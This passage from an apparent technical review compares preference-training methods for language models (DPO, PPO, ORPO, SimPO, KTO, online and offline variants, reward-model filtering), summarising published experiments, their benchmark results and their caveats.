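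| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO did better on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It led by 1.3 points in reasoning, while results for factual knowledge and instruction following were about the same.

PPO's safety lead over DPO comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Its users seem to prefer more toxic answers, and training on their choices cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored on average 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety.

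Much of PPO's coding lead also comes from DPO making the model worse at coding. Training on Nectar with DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO raised it slightly to 45.6. But on the same dataset, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points and PPO by only 3.5. PPO changing the model less might explain these results, but not those on UltraFeedback, where PPO improved both coding and truthfulness more than DPO did.

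Ivison and colleagues report that the average lead is statistically significant, and a paired test on the five averages in the table gives a p-value of about 0.04. This test doesn't measure how much results vary between repeated training runs. The paper's two scores for its standard PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix, give some idea of that variation. They differ by 0.5 points for nominally the same set-up, compared with a lead of 0.7 points.

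### Better data, larger reward models and more prompts

The choice of preference data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, and average scores ranged from 51.5 for a later Chatbot Arena collection to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. DPO on UltraFeedback scored at least 2.3 points higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets used to compare the algorithms. It raised the SFT model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8 and its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's on every dataset.

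Dataset size did not explain the ranking. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, almost the same as training on the 158,530 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data. Both HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback average each answer's ratings on several separate qualities. Choosing UltraFeedback pairs by this average gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 when they were chosen by a single overall rating.

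A separate reward model can be larger than the policy, an option plain DPO lacks. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, against 61.0 for DPO. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model that scores higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, does not necessarily train a better policy. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on about 260,000 pairs from several datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it scored 61.6, slightly below the earlier 62.2.

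The team also gave PPO extra prompts without labelled answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% when PPO used the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average. In a smaller check on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 65.8.

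These gains took a lot of computing time. On UltraFeedback, DPO ran for 9 hours on Google's TPU chips, while PPO ran for three days and its reward model took about 10 more hours to train. The reward model accounts for only about a seventh of the extra time. Generating rollouts took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The team also tried a faster PPO run that generated answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut the time from 60 hours (the appendix's figure for the standard run, not three days) to 12. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, which left PPO only 0.1 points ahead of DPO.

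### Larger margins in dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a clearer advantage for PPO. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with each method on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties.

Another comparison used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models. Starting from a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Further supervised fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO to 71.8%, and then discarding pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. DPO's answers were also less helpful, scoring −2.86 relative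 to a published model, compared with +1.69 for PPO.

For programming, the team used Code Llama and APPS, a collection of competitive programming problems with test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the SFT model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests divided them into chosen and rejected ones. If no program was correct, a solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems that a model solved with at least one of five attempts:

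| Code Llama size | SFT | DPO on sampled programs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

DPO made the model worse at every size, while PPO helped only the two larger models. On CodeContest, a harder set, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no problems and often wrote meaningless fragments. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems and the SFT model 15.2%. PPO's reward in programming came from the tests, so a separate reward model cannot explain its lead there.

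PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. A basic version with batches of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. If only the basic version had been tested, DPO would have appeared better for code. On the dialogue data, the same changes made little difference, and even basic PPO scored higher than DPO when an outside reward model rated the responses.

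### Near ties in newer comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows no consistent winner. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset and tested it with both methods. They started from two SFT versions of each of five base models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained all ten on their own dataset and on two existing ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored the models' answers to AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, out of ten.

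The paper is about the dataset and doesn't dwell on the algorithms, but its results allow 30 comparisons per judge. Averaged over the ten starting points, PPO's score minus DPO's was:

| Preference data | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| TaP | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Huozi-RLHF | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | −0.24 | +0.01 |

On Huozi-RLHF, a set of human preferences, changing the judge reversed the ranking. Differences between individual models were larger than these averages. On Chinese-DPO-Pairs, for example, GPT-4o scored one PPO-trained Llama model 0.89 points below its DPO counterpart and a PPO-trained Qwen model 0.56 points above its counterpart. A study that tested only one of these models would have reported a clear winner.

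He et al., whose GPU-hours appear in the cost comparison above, also repeated their runs on Anthropic's dialogue data with three random seeds. With GPT-5.2 as judge, DPO led both PPO and GRPO by about three points on average. The standard deviation was 0.5 points for DPO and 3.0 for PPO, so a single PPO run could easily have given a different result. When a separate reward model scored the answers instead, DPO came last of the three.

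The order was different again on UltraFeedback, where DPO had a win rate of 69.1% against the SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, compared with 72.5% for PPO and 74.2% for GRPO. Such mixed results are consistent with the theory of Shi and colleagues, in which either method can win depending on how well each network can represent what it has to learn.

### What equal data, model judges and small models leave open

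Comparing methods on the same pairs helps a team that has a set of labels and wants the best model from it. A team short of computing time could use the hours that DPO saves for more pairs or a larger policy, but none of the DPO and PPO comparisons above tests this. They also don't hold staff time equal, although Xu's results for code show how much PPO can depend on finding the right settings.

Matching computation across methods is feasible. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods at nearly equal GPU-hours and counts generated answers, judge calls and training separately. Its method, DENPO, scored 57.9 on a short version of AlpacaEval, against 45.6 for a competitor. But all of those methods generate answers during training, so the result doesn't show whether PPO makes better use of its extra GPU-hours than DPO would.

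Language-model judges add another difficulty because they can favour answers that resemble the preferences used in training, particularly if they come from the same family as the model that labelled the pairs. Ivison and colleagues saw signs of this when they continued PPO for three passes through UltraFeedback's prompts. GPT-4's ratings of the answers kept rising, so the longest run would have looked best on those ratings alone. But accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and the ability to follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass.

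Most of the policies had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 34 billion, which is small compared with leading models. Model size may change the outcome, since PPO's gain over the SFT model grew with size in Xu's code results.

### Fresh answers or a separate reward model

PPO's advantage, where it has one, could come from the separate reward model or from fresh answers. To find out which, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, the DPO variant with a squared loss, for every run in the main comparison, with policies of 770 million parameters and four datasets of summaries and dialogue.

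The team first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human choices and used it to relabel all the pairs. They used this model in place of human labellers and also to evaluate the results. In the offline condition, the policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online condition, a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on those same pairs, then labelled new pairs generated by the policy at each step. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was wide for summaries and helpfulness and narrower for the other two. The offline policies had an advantage in tuning, because the team searched over learning rates, $\beta$ and training lengths for them but used fixed settings for the online ones.

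Next, the team saved every pair from the online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, but training in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. The shuffled run used the same answers and the same labels from the separate preference model, but the answers no longer matched the policy as it learned from them. On Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled run came much closer to the online one, so this match matters less for some data.

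Training on better answers did not close the gap either. The final online policy, which had a high win rate, wrote both answers in each pair, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, probably because they resembled what the policy would write at the start of training.

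The separate preference model was more accurate than a policy of the same size at predicting which answer the judge would prefer. But accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gap between online and offline training, because offline policies that ranked the pairs more accurately did not write better answers. Online policies ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time and still had higher win rates. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but remained.

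In a newer experiment, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They kept the source of the labels fixed and varied how often the copy of the model that generates answers received the policy's latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the copy was updated after every training step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. For mathematics, the labels came from an automatic checker that compared the final answer with the correct one. For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst answers.

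| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

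MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points in mathematics, where no run used a trained reward model, so the gain must come from training on more recently generated answers. In chat, offline DPO scored far lower than the other methods even though it used the same reward model. Online DPO and GRPO differed little in mathematics, and each scored higher than the other on one chat benchmark.

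The large chat margins warrant some caution because the same reward model supplied the training labels and helped select the checkpoints, and the policies learned to write longer answers to get higher scores from it. Online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together avoided that loss, and the resulting model scored 57.3% on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

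Fresh answers did not help in every experiment. In He and colleagues' comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data, online DPO beat the SFT model 81.7% of the time, less than offline DPO's 84.3%. On UltraFeedback the two did equally well, although IPO gained two points from going online. At small KL divergences on the dialogue data, offline DPO also had a higher win rate than GRPO, the opposite of Tang's result. One possible reason is that online training replaced human labels with a reward model's predictions. Lanchantin's offline and online runs used the same source of labels, so fresher answers did not come with worse labels.

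Xu and colleagues also repeated DPO on new answers from the latest policy, labelled by a reward model, but this closed only part of the gap with PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO's lead in GPT-4's comparisons narrowed from 12 points to 8. On SafeRLHF, the repeated rounds brought the share of safe answers to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but left the answers much less helpful.

Ultra-DPO tests the opposite combination, scoring fresh answers with only the implicit reward. He et al. report win rates of 87.8% on the dialogue data and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, which are 3.5 and 9.3 points above ordinary DPO. The method is their own, and it has an extra setting that controls how strongly the policy reinforces changes it has already made. When they loosened the restraint on the policy too far, it drifted rapidly and its win rate fell.

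Where PPO has an advantage, the evidence suggests that most of it comes from training on newly generated answers, but the value of those answers depends on how accurately they are scored. A separate reward model can still help label them, as it did in the further rounds of DPO that Lin and colleagues ran.

The answers also do not have to come from the latest version of the model. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data slightly did no harm, and in Lanchantin's mathematics runs, a generator up to 100 steps out of date worked as well as one updated at every step. For chat, Lanchantin's team found 100 steps too unstable and used 5 or 10. Between generator updates, all the answers can be generated in parallel while training continues, so a team can gain much of the benefit of online training without making every training step wait for new answers.

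## Experiments on what supervised fine-tuning, the reference model and preference data still contribute

DPO still relies on an SFT model, a reference model and preference pairs. In 2024, several teams published losses that don't require all three. Their experiments show what each part contributes and what a project loses by removing it.

### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Rafailov and colleagues start DPO from an SFT model, or from a substitute fine-tuned on the chosen answers, so that the reference model resembles whatever produced the answers in the preference pairs. The pairs then compare answers that the policy might produce.

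Supervised fine-tuning can also make bad answers more probable, because its loss raises the probability of the example answer without penalizing bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data. The chosen and rejected answers both became more probable, presumably because a rejected answer is still a reply and shares much of the chosen one's style.

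ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, adds the missing penalty to the fine-tuning loss. A single run on preference pairs then takes a pretrained model all the way to the finished one, with no SFT stage beforehand and no reference model. If $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log\frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right).$$

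The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and $\sigma(\log 1.5) = 0.6$. The first term is then 0.69 and the second is 0.51 before weighting. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 0.74, most of it from the fine-tuning term.

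By the operation counts used earlier, fine-tuning on the chosen answer and then running DPO on the pair takes $22N$ operations per token position, while ORPO takes $12N$.

On the first version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 71.8% of the time after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. A weak baseline probably explains much of the gap. DPO raised the SFT model's win rate by only two points, and when the ORPO team trained Llama 2 with SFT and DPO in the same way, they could not evaluate its answers.

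Zephyr-β, which another team trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, is a fairer comparison. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. Their model scored 87.9% on the first version of AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr-β, and 11.3% on the harder second version, against 11.0%. Training on a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback raised ORPO's scores to 91.4% and 12.2%. The standard errors were about one point, so ORPO roughly matched SFT followed by DPO in this comparison.

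Among small models, ORPO did better against DPO as model size increased. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, ORPO's win rate rose only from 49% to 58% over the same range.

Later tests gave less support for skipping SFT. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that ORPO did better when it started from an SFT checkpoint than from a base model. Even then, it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups. ORPO's fine-tuning term may still help preserve other skills. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, ORPO raised one Mistral model's score from 28% to 42%, while DPO lowered it to 22%. But ORPO lowered a second Mistral model's score by almost four points.

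The choice of loss also matters. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained Llama models with and without a prior SFT stage. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers that rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO, their own loss, did about as well without SFT as with it at 13 and 30 billion parameters. With the newer Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, KTO alone scored 11.3 on AlpacaEval, compared with 10.6 after SFT, but 57.9% on GSM8K, compared with 60.2%. (The two runs used different values of $\beta$.)

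A capable base model can therefore sometimes go straight to preference training. This saves only a modest amount of computing time, since SFT was already one of the less compute-intensive stages. ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen answer in each pair, so a person or another language model still has to write good example answers.

### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, or simple preference optimization, keeps the SFT stage and removes the reference model. To see what has to replace it, consider length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a long answer scores worse than a short one whatever its quality. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same answer, which has fallen by a similar amount, and most of the length effect cancels. Without a reference model, something else must correct for length, and SimPO simply divides by the number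 of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The number $\gamma$ is a target margin. If a chosen answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of $-48$ and a rejected answer of 80 tokens has $-52$, their averages per token are $-0.48$ and $-0.65$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the settings Meng and colleagues used for the Llama 3 base model, the scaled gap is 0.34. The model already ranks the pair correctly, but the gap is below the target of 1, so the loss is still 1.08.

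Meng and colleagues also made the change because, in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the preferred one. SimPO uses average log-probability, the quantity that guides generation, as its reward, so it can't have this mismatch.

They compared SimPO with eight other preference losses. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge and a statistical correction for answer length:

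| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but removing the reference model doesn't by itself explain the gain. Without the division by length, the win rate for the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

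Tuning may also account for part of SimPO's lead. The team searched four learning rates for every method. They also listed three values of $\beta$ for DPO, which makes 12 combinations, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, which makes 48. They report tuning every baseline thoroughly, but a wider search gives a method more chances to find a setting that scores well by luck.

SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than DPO on the same eight GPUs. DPO with stored reference log-probabilities needs just as little memory.

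SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so in principle it could reach a low loss while its answers become much worse. Meng and colleagues saw no such collapse. The policy stayed fairly close to the SFT model, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive, but it gives no experiment to support this.

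Training with a preference loss can make a model worse at tasks the loss doesn't target, such as mathematics. SimPO, which uses no reference model, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 28% to 22% in the Mistral base setup and from 40% to 35% in the instruct setup. DPO, which does use one, lowered accuracy just as much in the base setup but did not lower it in the instruct setup. A reference model therefore offers some protection, but not reliably.

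Ethayarajh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the reference model from KTO. GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.5%, while scores on three other benchmarks fell by about a point each. The version without a reference model was also more sensitive to the weight placed on good answers. Moving that weight slightly in either direction from the required value lowered scores on some benchmarks by several points.

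### Single good or bad labels instead of pairs

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) instead changes the kind of data needed. It needs only a good or bad label for each answer, such as a user's thumbs-up, and no second answer to the same prompt. Its loss is adapted from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

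For an answer with log-ratio $r = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the loss is $1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ if the label is good and $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ if it is bad. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Optional weights can make one kind of error count for more. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 1$, a good answer with a log-ratio of $+2$ has a loss of 0.475, and a bad answer with a log-ratio of $-4$ has a loss of 0.378.

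DPO compares an answer with the other answer in its pair, while KTO compares it with $z_0$, which rises whenever the policy drifts in general. If training makes good answers more likely only by moving the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer and averaging the log-ratios. This estimate is biased but avoids generating new answers.

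Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad answers, which let them compare KTO with DPO on the same data. When they trained the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback, it scored 40.0% on GSM8K with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. With only one answer from each pair, and so half the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. In another test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO after discarding up to 90% of the good answers, and it still did at least as well as it did when trained with DPO on the full set.

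Meng and colleagues also found that KTO did better than DPO on GSM8K, scoring 38.5% against 21.8% on nearly the same setup. Their results differ on AlpacaEval 2, where KTO trailed DPO in every column of the table above. KTO may therefore be better than DPO at preserving a model's mathematical ability but worse at winning chat comparisons.

Ethayarajh's team tested an even cruder signal by running a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of $+1$ for every chosen answer and $-1$ for every rejected one. Training therefore needed neither a learned reward model nor new answers from the policy. This method matched DPO on six of seven models and fell behind only at 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

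The main argument for KTO is that good-or-bad labels are more plentiful and cheaper than comparisons. That seems plausible for a product whose users already click feedback buttons, but the main experiments took their labels from existing preference datasets, so they show that the loss can use such labels, not how much money a team would save. In its standard form, KTO also still needs a reference model and someone to judge the answers.

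### Where preference pairs come from

DPO learns from the same preference pairs as a reward model, so the data collection stage does not change. In Ivison and colleagues' comparisons, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

Preference pairs can be built from the model's own answers. For the two instruct columns in the table above, Meng and colleagues generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with the model they were about to train. PairRM, a small trained ranking model, scored the answers, and the best and worst became a pair. These pairs are close to on-policy, so they cover mistakes the model actually makes. But the method relies on a scorer that can distinguish between five answers from the same model. Replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model gave significantly better results. SimPO therefore still depended on a reward model for its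 labels here, although its loss does not use one.

The opposite approach takes both answers from other models and needs no scorer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one in some consistent way, even if it isn't good in absolute terms, and that preference training can then push the model further in that direction.

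Their simplest test counted bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. The team then used DPO to train the original model to prefer three headings to two, and the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. In this test, the pairs determined whether the model used more or fewer headings, but not how many it ended up using.

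The same pattern holds for better answers, though the effect is smaller. The team removed all UltraFeedback answers written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on those pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

The largest test used the Tülu 3 recipe. Its original preference data came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o rated the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the SFT model, but had one small model write all the chosen answers and a smaller model from the same family write all the rejected ones. They needed no labelling because they always treated the larger model's answer as the better one.

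| Preference pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs worked as well as training on the original data, and generating the pairs took about 6% as much computation. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and using its labels instead made little difference. The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 57.5, no better than the model those answers were used to improve.

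An analysis of logistic regression explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. It represents each model as a direction and measures its quality by the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. If the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, training towards the better teacher and away from the worse one adds the difference between their directions to the student's. The useful part of this difference has size $(0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.072$. The teachers' errors do harm only where they line up with the student's own, and the student improves as long as that overlap is below $0.072/0.8 = 0.09$. Unrelated errors hardly overlap when there are many dimensions. Training must also stop before the student learns the teachers' mistakes.

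A quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers does not always improve the trained model. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as sources of the answers. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it had been after SFT. Both answers became less likely in those runs. The team suspects that the rejected answers were so much better than the trained model's own that making them less likely removed good behaviour.

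No experiment here directly compares on-policy pairs with small-model pairs. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the average rose by only 0.4 points, compared with six in the Tülu experiment. But the Llama model had already been through its developer's full post-training and had less room to improve.

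Ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them also captures only general quality. A developer who wants a particular tone, or wants the model to refuse some requests and not others, can't expect a larger model's answers to differ from a smaller one's in that way. For such goals, someone still has to state the preference by labelling pairs or writing instructions for a judge.

### Reward models as filters

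Public preference datasets contain many questionable pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five of these datasets with an independent reward model. In four, the model scored the chosen answer higher only 70 to 80% of the time. The team calls the remaining pairs misaligned, but InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about as often, so the reward model may match the labels about as well as a second person would.

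The better evidence comes from training on the filtered data. Djuhera and colleagues first kept the 170,000 pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that the reward model scored both sufficiently high and above the rejected one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 with TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The model trained on the filtered set did worse on coding and on following instructions because the filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information.

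The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, which raised the average to 55.4. Finally, they added 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems with less polished prompts, which raised it to 56.0. The finished dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on all eight models they tried. UltraMix draws on five datasets, including TuluDPO, so part of the gain may come from variety. Reward scores alone were not enough, since the last and smallest addition, which relaxed the standard for prompts, brought a clear improvement.

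Preparing UltraMix required running two models on all five datasets, an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the scores and a 70-billion-parameter language model for labels such as topic and difficulty. The team has published the annotations, so others can reuse them for these pairs, but a company with its own data would have to annotate it.

*Filtered DPO* brings the reward model back more completely. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) train one on the same pairs that DPO will use. At the start of each pass through the data, the current policy generates an answer to every remaining prompt. If the reward model scores that answer above the chosen one, the method discards the pair. They reason that an answer's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls, so raising the probability of a poor chosen answer takes probability away from better ones.

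They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data. A quarter of the answers came from the original dataset and the rest from the SFT model. GPT-4o preferred the filtered model to the SFT model 62.8% of the time for helpfulness, compared with 54.3% for plain DPO. For harmlessness, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%. The reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, so the gain came from using those pairs twice. The policies had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

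This result is in some tension with delta learning. Morimura and colleagues discard pairs whose chosen answer is worse than the policy's own, but Geng and colleagues improve a model with chosen answers no better than its own. The size of the gap between the two answers in a pair may partly explain the difference. In Morimura's main experiments, a low-quality pair consisted of two samples from the SFT model, ranked by score. A high-quality pair combined the best of 16 samples with a random one of the other 15. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The high-quality pairs therefore had both better chosen answers and wider gaps, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

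On the same data, with a 160-million-parameter policy, replacing half the high-quality pairs with low-quality ones made DPO's results worse but left PPO's about the same. PPO trains on new answers and uses the pairs only to learn how to score those answers, so a low-quality chosen answer does less harm. On this evidence, a team that leaves out the reward model should expect to put more effort into its data.

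### The reward model's other jobs

Besides scoring rollouts, a trained reward model does several jobs that a project has to reassign if it doesn't have one:

| Job | Where it occurs | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the SFT checkpoint | InstructGPT | Benchmarks, or a judge that compares sample answers |
| Starting the value model | InstructGPT | DPO and GRPO have no value model; PPO with a rule as reward must start it from another network |
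| Picking the best of several answers | Best-of-128 sampling; the on-policy pairs for SimPO | A test, a judge or DPO's implicit reward |
| Filtering preference pairs | UltraMix, Filtered DPO | A judge, or a similarity measure such as CHES |
| Scoring answers to unlabelled prompts | PPO | A test, a judge, or the size rule from delta learning |

Validation loss can be a poor guide to choosing the SFT checkpoint. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes through the data. The validation loss got worse after the first pass, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. A team that relied on the loss would have stopped far too early. Teams need some way to judge the answers themselves, and the easiest for OpenAI was the reward model it was going to train anyway.

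When a project uses a scoring model to label or filter preference data, it moves the work of generating and scoring answers into data preparation. The number of answers can be similar to that in the reinforcement learning loop that DPO removed. Meng and colleagues generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. With about 60,000 prompts, that comes to roughly 300,000 answers, more than the rollouts in InstructGPT's whole reinforcement learning stage. The work is easier to organise, though, because the team can generate and score all the answers before training starts.

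## What developers of released models kept and dropped

A team that drops its reward model needs another way to do each of that model's jobs. Developers' technical reports show that many teams no longer train a separate network to score answers. But most of their pipelines are no shorter than InstructGPT's, because developers who dropped one stage usually added another.

### From PPO to DPO

Zephyr-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, was the first widely known success of DPO. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four models' answers to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response. Training had only these two stages, with no trained reward model and no sampling during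 training.

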